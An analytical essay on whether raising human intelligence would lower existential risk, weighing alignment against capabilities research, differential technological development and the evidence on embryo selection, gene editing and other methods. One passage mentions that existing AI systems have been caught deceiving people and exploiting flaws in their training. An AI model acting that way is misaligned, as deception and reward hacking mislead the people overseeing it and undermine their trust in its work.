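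Torres considers intelligence augmentation a "mixed bag" for reducing terrorism. It might make apocalyptic believers, who divide humanity into the saved and the damned, less dangerous if it helped them see the world as others do. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly theorizes that as people became better at abstract reasoning, they became better at taking other people's perspectives, which contributed to the decline of violence. But extreme environmentalists who want humanity gone often start from true beliefs about the damage people do to nature. Greater intelligence might help them learn more about that damage and about how to kill.

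Torres thinks augmentation could partly solve the problem of error, because cleverer people would make fewer mistakes. Harris agrees, and cites the astronomer Martin Rees's joke that a global village will have its global village idiots and that just one could be too many. Moral enhancement would do little about a well-meaning idiot. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

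If augmentation makes error less likely and terror more likely, its overall effect depends on which is the greater danger today. Suppose it halves the risk from error. If it also multiplies the risk from terror by 17, the total risk falls only if error is now more than 32 times as dangerous as terror. If it multiplies the risk from terror by three, the total risk falls if error is more than four times as dangerous. Error may well be that much more dangerous now, because governments with thousands of warheads have come close to using them by mistake, while no terrorist has yet had a weapon that could end civilisation. That could change as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

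Some errors have little to do with intelligence. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without a filter. A cleverer supervisor might have remembered, but a machine that could not start without its filter would have prevented the error more reliably.

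Sverdlovsk also shows how the two categories overlap. The leak was an accident, but the anthrax was there only because a government had made it as a weapon. Most of the scientists who made it were neither terrorists nor careless, and many believed they were defending their country.

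## Whether added intelligence speeds up danger more than protection

Suppose nobody is malicious and augmentation makes all research faster. New vaccines would arrive sooner, but so would new ways of modifying viruses. Research on making AI safe would speed up, and so would research on making it powerful. If everything sped up equally, perhaps the same developments would happen, only sooner. The worry is that dangerous research would speed up more than protective research.

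### The order in which inventions arrive

Bostrom has argued since 2002 that the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defines his policy of differential technological development as slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that add to existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies.

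It matters who gets a technology first, and when, even if continued research will eventually give people every important capability that technology can provide, as Bostrom is willing to suppose. A vaccine that arrives a year before a new virus saves far more people than one that arrives a year after. Slowing research is therefore not necessarily futile, though a common objection is that if one country cuts the funding, another will do the work. Bostrom notes that scientists hardly ever say this when offered more funding.

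*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on Bostrom's later work, assumes that humanity would be safe if it discovered every possible technology at once, and that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. For example, strict laboratory surveillance might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system. The assumption is optimistic, since there may be no defense against some weapons.

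In 2002 Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously because they reduce many risks at once. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage and doubts that people can sort technologies so easily into defensive and offensive. He has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help people keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence people. Even a missile shield might make a country more willing to attack first, because it would no longer fear retaliation.

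The principle also does not clearly settle whether to slow augmentation. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the book's arguments, uses the principle to argue both for slowing augmentation, because it is a possible path to superintelligence, and against slowing it, because it would help people prepare for superintelligence.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom divides existential risks into state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the longer humanity goes without a defence against large asteroids, the more likely it is to be hit by one. A step risk arises once, during a transition. Crossing a minefield is an example, and crossing it twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence could be a step risk, at least if it happens quickly.

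EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia entry, associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity. It infers that, since human activity causes most existential risk, transitions cause most of it too. This is too simple, because people made nuclear weapons, yet the danger of nuclear war has accumulated for decades without any new transition.

Faster progress reduces state risks if it brings humanity to a safer condition sooner. Its effect on a step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step.

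The following figures are illustrative. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.2% a year for 50 years and then a step risk of 20%, after which it is safe. Its chance of survival is

0.998^50 × 0.8 ≈ 72%

If augmentation shortens the wait to 35 years and doesn't change the step risk, the chance rises to about 75%. But the step risk may rise if people are less prepared when they reach the step. Augmentation does net harm if it raises the step risk above about 22.4%, so waiting 15 fewer years offsets only 2.4 extra percentage points of step risk. This limit is higher if waiting is more dangerous.

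| State risk per year | Survival without augmentation | Step risk above which augmentation does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 79% | 20.2% |
| 0.2% | 72% | 22.4% |
| 1% | 48% | 31.2% |

The last row uses Hellman's rough figure for the failure of nuclear deterrence, though a nuclear war might not kill everyone. Bostrom thinks the true figure is low. He says an existential catastrophe within ten years would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it is now, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might allow much better preparation. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the step risk from 20% to below about 18.4%.

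*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of another civilisation, so something must usually prevent a star from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it will probably stop us too. It is unlikely to be a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. So other dangers, including some nobody has thought of, may be greater than Bostrom supposes.

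But we may already have passed the obstacle, for example if life hardly ever begins. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread into space. The lack of evidence of alien civilizations is therefore a fairly weak reason to prefer the last row of the table.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses an economic model to study the same two kinds of risk. Faster development can reduce state risks. If each level of technology has its own yearly danger, a society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level. The view that anyone concerned about the long term should want technology to develop more slowly, which the paper describes as common, can therefore be wrong about these risks. Faster development doesn't help much if most of the danger is in moving from one level to the next.

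The same danger can also be seen as either a state risk or a step risk. Bostrom treats superintelligence as a step that humanity will take, well or badly. *New cause area* treats it more like a state risk, because somebody might build an unsafe system in any year before a solution is found. Its rough guess is that finding a solution in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about one percentage point. This counts only the benefit of finishing earlier. If augmentation also made an unsafe system easier to build, the yearly risk would rise until a solution was found.

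### Less time, but more insight

Bostrom first imagines something that speeds up everything equally. The same events would happen in the same order, so augmentation can change the outcome only by speeding up some things more than others. He supposes that it would mainly speed up large changes in technology and politics, while daily life went on at its usual pace. More would then happen in each lifetime, and people would reach the dangerous steps sooner.

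Whether that is bad depends on what kind of preparation the step needs. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. After five such wars, the chance of survival would be 59%. The best preparation would be to give up war before anyone invented the weapon, much as the countries of the European Union stopped fighting one another after centuries of war. If people learn to do this mainly from experience, over generations, augmentation leaves fewer generations to learn it.

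Superintelligence may be a different sort of problem, because nobody can practise on one beforehand. Bostrom thinks that making it safe depends on foresight and theory, so the number of years available may matter less than how much progress people have made on the problem by the time superintelligence arrives, and how able they are then. Augmentation would make them more able. If it shortens the time available only because people are thinking faster, they can still do the same amount of thinking before superintelligence arrives.

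He gives two reasons to expect added intelligence to help safety research more than AI development. AI developers can make progress by trial and error, whereas safety research depends more on exceptional insight. It also takes foresight to see that safety matters, so a more intelligent society would probably start working on it earlier. He tentatively concludes that raising human intelligence is desirable, at least for dealing with the danger from superintelligence.

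This view was reasonable in 2014, when hardly anyone had an AI system worth running safety experiments on. It is weaker now that researchers run such experiments routinely. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom later argued that safety research will probably advance fastest once people have built a very capable system and can test it. He suggests reaching that point quickly and then pausing, perhaps for weeks or months, before using the system. If much of the preparation has to happen during the pause, calendar time matters again, because cleverer researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

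### Ideas, legwork and time

*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues, contrary to Bostrom, that augmentation might speed up dangerous AI research more than the things that restrain it. tsvibt says he does not believe many of the essay's reasons as he states them, though some give him "real pause".

He divides research towards AGI into "Red" and "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and scales them up in huge data centres. Blue research looks for new ideas, often with ordinary computers. Blue research depends more on very difficult ideas, so he expects it to gain more directly from added intelligence. It may also attract gifted people who like technical puzzles they can work on alone. Regulators would find it hard to control because they can find a data centre by its electricity use but can't easily find a few people with a new theory.

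Regulation may depend less on new ideas than on work and time. People already know how to explain the danger of AGI, but someone has to explain it to thousands of officials. Those officials need time to take in frightening news, negotiate rules and deal with other crises, while companies lobby against the rules. Most people alive today would get little or no augmentation, so they wouldn't do any of this faster.

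Changes in values may be slow for similar reasons. Persuading a researcher to give up her field takes patience and tact, which don't depend mainly on IQ. She also needs time to decide what she cares about and what else she could do with her life.

Amdahl's law shows why these differences matter. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job shortens the whole job only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a project would take *T* years, a share *p* of that time depends on ideas, and ideas start to come *s* times as fast, the project takes

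*T* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous technology is due in 30 years and 80% of the work on it is limited by ideas. Protection against it is due in 25 years, but only 40% of that work is limited by ideas.

| | Years until ready now | If ideas come twice as fast | If ideas come instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| Protection | 25 | 20 | 15 |

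Without augmentation, protection arrives five years before the danger. If ideas come twice as fast, both arrive sooner, but the danger arrives two years before the protection. The order reverses once ideas come about 1.6 times as fast as now.

The table assumes that the speed-up starts today. If it starts in 20 years instead, and ideas and legwork are spread evenly over each project, protection still arrives first, after 24 years, and the danger arrives after 26. With these figures, the order reverses only if the speed-up starts within the next ten years. Augmentation that works slowly may be less risky in this respect, though it would also help less.

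In 2020, testing and manufacturing delayed Covid vaccines more than a lack of ideas did. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, because the company had to test it on tens of thousands of people and learn to manufacture it. Cleverer designers could have saved a few days at most. However, the designers relied on decades of earlier research on RNA, which better ideas might have shortened by years, so how much the vaccine depended on ideas varies with whether one counts that earlier work.

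### Why alignment might gain less

*HIA and X-risk part 2* also argues that alignment research benefits less from added brainpower than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Capabilities researchers can try many things and quickly see which work. They can often combine a new training method with existing designs and data, so one idea leads to several more. Advances in computer hardware, mathematics and neuroscience also help them, and large numbers of them can work in parallel.

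According to tsvibt, the most important problems in alignment will appear only in real AGI, so experiments on today's systems reveal little about them. Progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions cannot work. He compares this to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, where researchers have proved that certain kinds of proof will never succeed. A newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably waste time, so adding people helps less than improving understanding. He also thinks alignment depends more on patience, humility and wisdom, which a rise in IQ might not improve.

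The claim by tsvibt that today's experiments reveal little is the most doubtful of these. Researchers have caught existing AI systems deceiving people and exploiting flaws in their training, which are at least early forms of the problems he worries about. If studying these failures teaches people how to control stronger systems, alignment is more like ordinary engineering than he thinks, but he may be right if stronger systems fail in entirely new ways.

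He adds that alignment gains mainly from extremely clever people, while capabilities research also gains from people who are only fairly clever. A large enough rise in IQ would make this difference a reason for augmentation, even though it seems at first to be a reason against it. If capabilities research could use everyone with an IQ above 130 and alignment research only those above 160, a 15-point gain for everyone would increase the capabilities pool 7-fold and the alignment pool 43-fold. Alignment would still have the smaller pool, though, and most of the people in it might prefer to work on capabilities.

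Even an equal speed-up could leave people worse off. If AGI is 30 years away and alignment will take 40, doubling the speed of both brings AGI in 15 years and alignment in 20. AGI still comes first, and people have lost 15 years in which they might have changed course. An equal speed-up is therefore harmless only if alignment would have been solved before AGI anyway, or if nothing else could have delayed AGI.

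### Where gifted people go

How much each kind of research gains also depends on where the additional gifted people choose to work. AI companies can offer high salaries and prestige. Alignment research, regulation and a decision to stop building dangerous systems mostly benefit everyone in the long run, and the people responsible for them seldom get much of that benefit. tsvibt notes that capabilities research has kept attracting people despite widely published warnings. The additional gifted people might well choose it too, even if they grow up knowing about the warnings.

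He thinks poor rewards for long-term work also do indirect damage, because people are less willing to cooperate if they doubt that others will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Suppose each hunter gets 10 if everyone joins in hunting a stag, nothing if he joins but someone else doesn't, and 4 if he hunts a hare alone. Joining is worthwhile if the chance that everyone else will join is above 40%. If a hare becomes worth 8, the chance has to be above 80%. High pay for capabilities research has the same effect.

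Augmentation could also bring the danger closer before any augmented person starts work. AI companies might hurry to finish AGI before more intelligent rivals replaced them or persuaded governments to stop them. A government that thought another country was augmenting its people might race to build AGI for fear of being overtaken.

However, governments can change the rewards without waiting for people to become more intelligent. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises proposals for speeding up research that makes AI systems safer or society more resilient, and for developing ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Pay and research grants could steer talented people towards this work. The same money would do more good after augmentation if it influenced what a larger number of gifted people chose to work on.

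### Which side needs ideas more

The result of the Amdahl calculation depends on figures that nobody has measured, and it reverses if protection depends more on ideas than danger does. With the two shares swapped, the danger arrives in 24 years and protection in 15, so protection's lead grows from five years to nine.

There is some reason to think the shares are closer to the second version, at least for AGI. tsvibt himself supposes that, at any given time, Red research is the most likely to set off a runaway increase in AI's abilities, and Red research needs money, chips and electricity more than it needs very hard ideas. Augmented people would add little to the danger if AGI comes fairly soon from scaling up existing methods, but they could add a good deal if it is many decades away and depends on new theories.

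*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* makes a stronger claim about protection, that building AGI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's people could not solve in the few decades available. It therefore aims for many people seven standard deviations above the average, which would be an IQ of 205 if the scale were meaningful that high. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

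If that is right, protection will not arrive in time without augmentation, so protection has no lead over danger that augmentation could erase. But nobody knows how capable a person must be to solve alignment, because nobody has solved it. It might need one extraordinary insight or thousands of ordinary improvements that merely clever people could contribute to.

Regulation sometimes depends on ideas too. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake without sending inspectors. Better seismology later made such explosions much easier to detect. Agreements on AI may have a similar problem, since each country would want to know whether the others were secretly training a dangerous system. Cleverer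 engineers could help detect such training, but they could also help a country hide it.

### Seeing the danger sooner

tsvibt also argues that it might be better for the leaders of capabilities research to be smarter. Most of them do not want everyone to die, so if AGI really would kill everyone, the ones who understood this would stop. Augmentation could also affect people who did not work it out for themselves. At present, a gifted AI researcher can dismiss her critics as people who don't understand the technology. That would be much harder if large numbers of people who were plainly cleverer than she was, and knew more about AI, nearly all told her to stop.

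This reply assumes that tsvibt is right about the danger. If he is wrong, more intelligent people may realise that sooner. The reply also assumes that people who recognise a danger will stop adding to it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies kept developing more powerful systems. Someone who expects a less careful rival to build a dangerous technology anyway may think it safer to build it first.

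The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons years before almost everyone else, and this led him to ask first for secrecy and later for faster research. In 1933, before anyone had split a uranium atom, he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and might lead to bombs. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their results on uranium secret, but a French group published theirs. That summer, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support faster research on uranium.

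## How far intelligence could be raised, and how soon

More intelligent people can affect the race between dangerous technology and protections against it only once they exist and are old enough for others to listen to them. Some methods can already raise intelligence by a few IQ points, mostly in children. Nobody has shown that any method can raise a healthy person's IQ by 30 points, the minimum for strong augmentation.

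### Iodine, lead and school

In the 1920s American companies began adding iodine to table salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil later used the records of Second World War recruits to estimate that the iodized salt had raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been getting the least iodine.

Lead still does a lot of damage outside rich countries. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. Education also affects IQ. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people in 2018 and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by one to five points.

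Iodine supplements and lead removal bring deprived children up to a level that other children already reach, and a child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt says that getting rid of lead poisoning should be a priority but will do little to raise the highest level of intelligence anyone reaches. These methods are also slow, since a child who escapes lead poisoning this year is unlikely to run a ministry before the 2060s.

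### Drugs

A drug could help the people who run ministries today. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that healthy adults scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests after taking modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, and 0.21 higher after taking methylphenidate (Ritalin). On an IQ test, gains of that size would be about 2 and 3 points, and they would wear off within a day.

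Even that may overstate what stimulants do. In a 2023 study by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 people had to fill a bag with the most valuable items they could carry, on a stimulant some days and a placebo on others. On the stimulants they worked longer and tried more combinations but chose less carefully, which would not make a minister's decisions safer. tsvibt dismisses drugs, along with brain training and better sleep, as "weaksauce".

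### How embryo selection works

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple about five viable embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, their child's IQ rises on average by

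15 × *r* × 0.71 × *m*

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The *r* is how well the score predicts IQ differences between siblings, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The 0.71 is √½, because siblings' polygenic scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population, which makes their standard deviation √½ as large. The *m* is how far the highest-scoring embryo in the batch typically stands above the batch's average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

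Adding more embryos soon stops helping much. Going from ten embryos to a thousand raises *m* to only 3.24, which roughly doubles the gain. A better score helps more, because doubling *r* always doubles the gain.

Genetic scores predict intelligence less accurately between siblings than between strangers. Suppose a variant happens to be common in families with money and books. It will predict test scores among strangers even if it has no effect on the brain, but it can't help parents choose between embryos who will grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to check their scores on pairs of siblings.

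### From 11 points to 3, and back to 7

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. This assumed a genetic score that captured all the relevant variation, and no such score existed. They expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much larger effects if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

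In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ (*r* ≈ 0.21). They simulated embryos by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men, and found that choosing the embryo with the highest score would raise IQ by an average of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

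*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on a genetics blog, estimates how well polygenic scores could ever predict IQ. Sibling studies suggest that the common variants in these scores explain at most 14% of the variance in measured IQ within families. At that limit, selecting among ten embryos would give a gain of about 6 points. According to the essay, a person's results on the same test taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

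The highest recent figure comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), published in April by Herasight, an American company that sells embryo screening. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, the company's genetic score predicted differences on a 13-question reasoning test with an *r* of about 0.36. A test this short is noisy, and the company's researchers argue that the score predicts real ability better than it predicts the test result. After correcting for the noise and adding a second sample, they put *r* at about 0.45.

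| Score | *r* between siblings | Average gain, best of 5 | Average gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score assumed in 2014 | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Real score used in 2019 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Estimated ceiling for common variants | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight's claim, before correction | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight's claim, after correction | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

I calculated these gains with the formula, so those for 2019 are slightly higher than the simulated results. Herasight's claim exceeds the supposed ceiling because of the correction. The ceiling also came from noisy tests, so a fair comparison would require raising it too.

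The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not about one short test. But Herasight kept secret how it built its score. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy. The researchers also used a weaker score built from public data and got similar results about siblings, which supports their general method but not the size of the company's figure.

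### What a couple would actually get

All these gains are averages over many couples, and a single child's IQ can be far from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with ten embryos, average parents and a much better polygenic score than the one they had. The selected child's expected IQ was 106, but 95% of such children would fall anywhere between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below 100.

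They also checked the method on 28 large families whose children had already grown up, using height because height scores were better. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five families, that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

Couples also lose embryos. Some embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, about 35% when the mother is 35 and 60% when she is 40, and others don't survive freezing or fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, modeled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the scores available in 2016, the gain shrank from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Better scores would increase these gains but wouldn't prevent the loss of embryos.

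Most parents would probably also care about traits other than IQ. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, and the scores predict all four equally well, they get half the gain in each that they would get by selecting for that trait alone.

### Screening in late 2026

Parents can already pay companies to screen embryos for IQ. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports from the laboratory of Herasight, which also screens for height, longevity and disease, and says outside experts were wary. Nucleus, another American company, offers to compare up to 20 embryos on hundreds of traits. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* likens Nucleus's promises to those of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed when its technology turned out not to work.

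Professional bodies mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics wrote in 2024 that clinics had gone ahead too fast on too little evidence, and EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* reports that in 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine judged it unready for clinical use. Their opinions are not binding. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies may use it to select embryos, and companies that advertise misleadingly face few consequences.

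Laws on embryo screening differ widely between countries. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, the United States did not regulate which traits parents could screen for, much of Europe allowed screening only for serious disease, and China and Israel did not permit selection for traits. British law also limited screening to serious diseases, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* noted at the time. But *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got around this limit by asking their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight.

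### Ten per cent of births

Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because it requires IVF. About 2.6% of American babies born in 2023, some 96,000, were conceived through IVF, so even 10% would mean nearly four times as many.

If 10% of the babies born each year gained 5 IQ points, which is a generous assumption, the average for each birth year would rise by 0.5 points. After 40 years, the adults born since the start would be aged 20 to 40. That covers 20 of the 45 years between ages 20 and 65, or about 44% of adults in that range, so the average for the whole range would be up by about 0.2 points (44% of 0.5). By comparison, test scores rose by about 11 points in a typical 40 years of the twentieth century.

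After 65 years, the average adult IQ would have risen by the full 0.5 points. With today's share of IVF births and the 2019 figure of a 2.5-point gain, it would rise by 0.03 points after 40 years. Selection would have a somewhat larger effect at the top of the scale, but even in the affected birth years, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by less than a fifth.

Current embryo selection is a weak method in tsvibt's sense, and it is unlikely to change how a country handles dangerous technology.

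### Many generations in a dish

Selection could do much more if scientists could repeat it without waiting for children to grow up. In *iterated embryo selection*, they would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and pick again, implanting an embryo only at the end. If Herasight's claim is right, each round of choosing one in ten would add about 7 points at first and less later as the useful variation ran out, so five rounds might add about 30.

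Nobody can yet turn other human cells into eggs that would produce a healthy baby, though Japanese scientists have done this in mice. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells. Fewer than one in ten of the eggs they fertilised developed to the stage at which a clinic would transfer an embryo, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected a clinical trial to be at least ten years away. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls laboratory-grown eggs and sperm a priority because they would give parents more embryos to choose from.

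tsvibt thinks that repeated selection, or editing stem cells before making an embryo from them, is "the way that will work". His estimate goes like this. Existing scores explain over 12% of the variance in IQ, so a person whose score is one standard deviation higher has an IQ about a third of a standard deviation higher. Laboratories could in theory produce a cell whose score is ten standard deviations above average. The resulting child would then be about 3.3 standard deviations above average in IQ, a gain of 50 points.

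I'm doubtful about the last step. No person has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average, so the estimate extends a straight line far past any data. The 12% also comes from comparing strangers. The same calculation gives about 31 points using the accuracy of the 2019 score and 67 using Herasight's claim. The cell would also need the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control when genes switch on as an embryo develops. tsvibt considers this the main unsolved problem.

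### Editing embryos

*Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of abandoned notes by Branwen, points out that editing would free parents from having to choose among several embryos, since a scientist would change the variants in a single one. However, a polygenic score can use a variant that is merely close to the one that affects the brain. Such a variant still works for prediction because people usually inherit the two together, but editing it would do nothing.

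Each variant also has a tiny effect, so a gain of even 5 points would probably take dozens of correct edits, and each edit could damage the DNA elsewhere. Anomaly has said that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away".

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. But that November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a start-up whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing. Preventive says it aims to prevent disease.

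### Changing an adult brain

If doctors could edit the brain cells of living adults, their intelligence might rise within months. An optimistic upper limit for the gain, according to tsvibt, is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects a much smaller gain than from editing an embryo, because many of the relevant genes act during childhood and many cells would not be edited.

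In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for him alone. It corrected one mutation in some of his liver cells, and the liver is the easiest organ to reach. Nobody has tried to raise an adult's intelligence by gene editing, which would require many changes in billions of brain cells behind a barrier that keeps most drugs out.

Brain-computer interfaces have helped paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but there is no evidence that they make anyone cleverer. tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with difficult thinking, since nobody knows what the computer should do to the signals. He is a little more hopeful about connecting distant parts of one brain, or connecting two people's brains. He guesses that a large effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Existing implants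 have fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

### What seven standard deviations would mean

By tsvibt's estimate, his favoured method would take an average child only about halfway to his goal of seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 205. If a million children had an average IQ of 150 and varied as much as people do now, about 120 of them would reach that goal. So his figure is not arithmetically absurd, provided somebody can make the method work on a very large scale.

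An IQ of 205 is seven standard deviations above average, but it measures only how rare that level of intelligence would be. Height is easier to interpret. Karavani and colleagues use an average of 176 cm for men and a standard deviation of 6 cm, so a man seven standard deviations above average would be 218 cm tall. We know exactly what that means because a centimetre is the same length at any height.

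Even the estimated rarity of very high ability is unreliable, because such ability may be more or less common than the bell curve implies. If heights followed the curve all the way up, almost certainly nobody alive would be taller than 218 cm, yet American professional basketball teams have employed more than a dozen men above that height.

One could instead define the goal by DNA, as a chosen polygenic score. A laboratory could measure the score precisely, but the score is only a prediction of intelligence. Chicken breeders did push a trait far beyond its natural range, and modern broilers weigh about four times as much at eight weeks as the birds of the 1950s. But the breeders could weigh the chickens in every generation, and they also bred birds with bad legs and weak hearts. Someone trying to do the same with intelligence would wait two decades for each result and would have no scale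 for measuring it.

I think the figure of seven standard deviations is best read as "much cleverer than anyone alive". That may be a coherent aim, but it gives no way to check whether seven would be enough, or whether five would.

### Who grows up first

The table assumes that the methods available now reach babies born in 2027, and that strong germline methods work by about 2037.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | Who gains | When they turn 30 |
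|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine and removing lead | A few, or about 15 for the most deprived | Children in poor conditions | 2057 |
| Stimulants | 2 or 3, for some hours | Adults | Already adult |
| Embryo selection | 2.5 to 5.5 before losses | Some IVF children | 2057 |
| Repeated selection or heavy editing of the germline | 30 to 67 on paper | Children of the first users | 2068 |
| Editing adult brains | Unknown, perhaps up to 45 | Adults | Already adult, if it ever works |
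| Brain implants | None shown | Adults | Already adult, if it ever works |

People who worry about AI may not have that long. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues published in April, gives his median date for an automated coder, an AI system that could take over all the programming at an AI company. That date is mid-2028, when a child conceived this month would be about one year old.

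Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outdo 90% of professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree this had happened by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together, these forecasts suggest roughly a 40% chance by 2050, when a child born in 2027 would be 23. But the institute also says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

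tsvibt replies that we probably do have time. If strong methods arrive in 2036 instead of 2046, their first beneficiaries turn 25 in about 2062 instead of 2072. That helps most if AGI would otherwise have come between those dates, and it helps somewhat if AGI comes later still, because those people will have had ten more years to work. A halt to AI development would make such a future more likely.

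The reply is right that a plan can be worth funding even if it pays off in only half of the possible futures. But the plan does nothing in the other half, where the danger is most urgent. Someone could also argue that if people do manage to build a safe and very capable AI system, it will find better ways to raise human intelligence than they would have found alone, so alignment should come first.

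### Who would use it, and who should

According to a UC Davis feature, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that some parents, many from the technology elite, were paying up to $50,000 for these tests. Price may be the easiest obstacle to remove. Branwen estimated in 2016 that selection would cost a couple already having IVF about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo.

IVF is a bigger obstacle, because the mother has to take hormones for weeks and then have a doctor remove her eggs with a needle. A woman who can't conceive otherwise may accept this gladly, but it is a lot to ask of hundreds of thousands of fertile women every year for an uncertain gain of 5 points.

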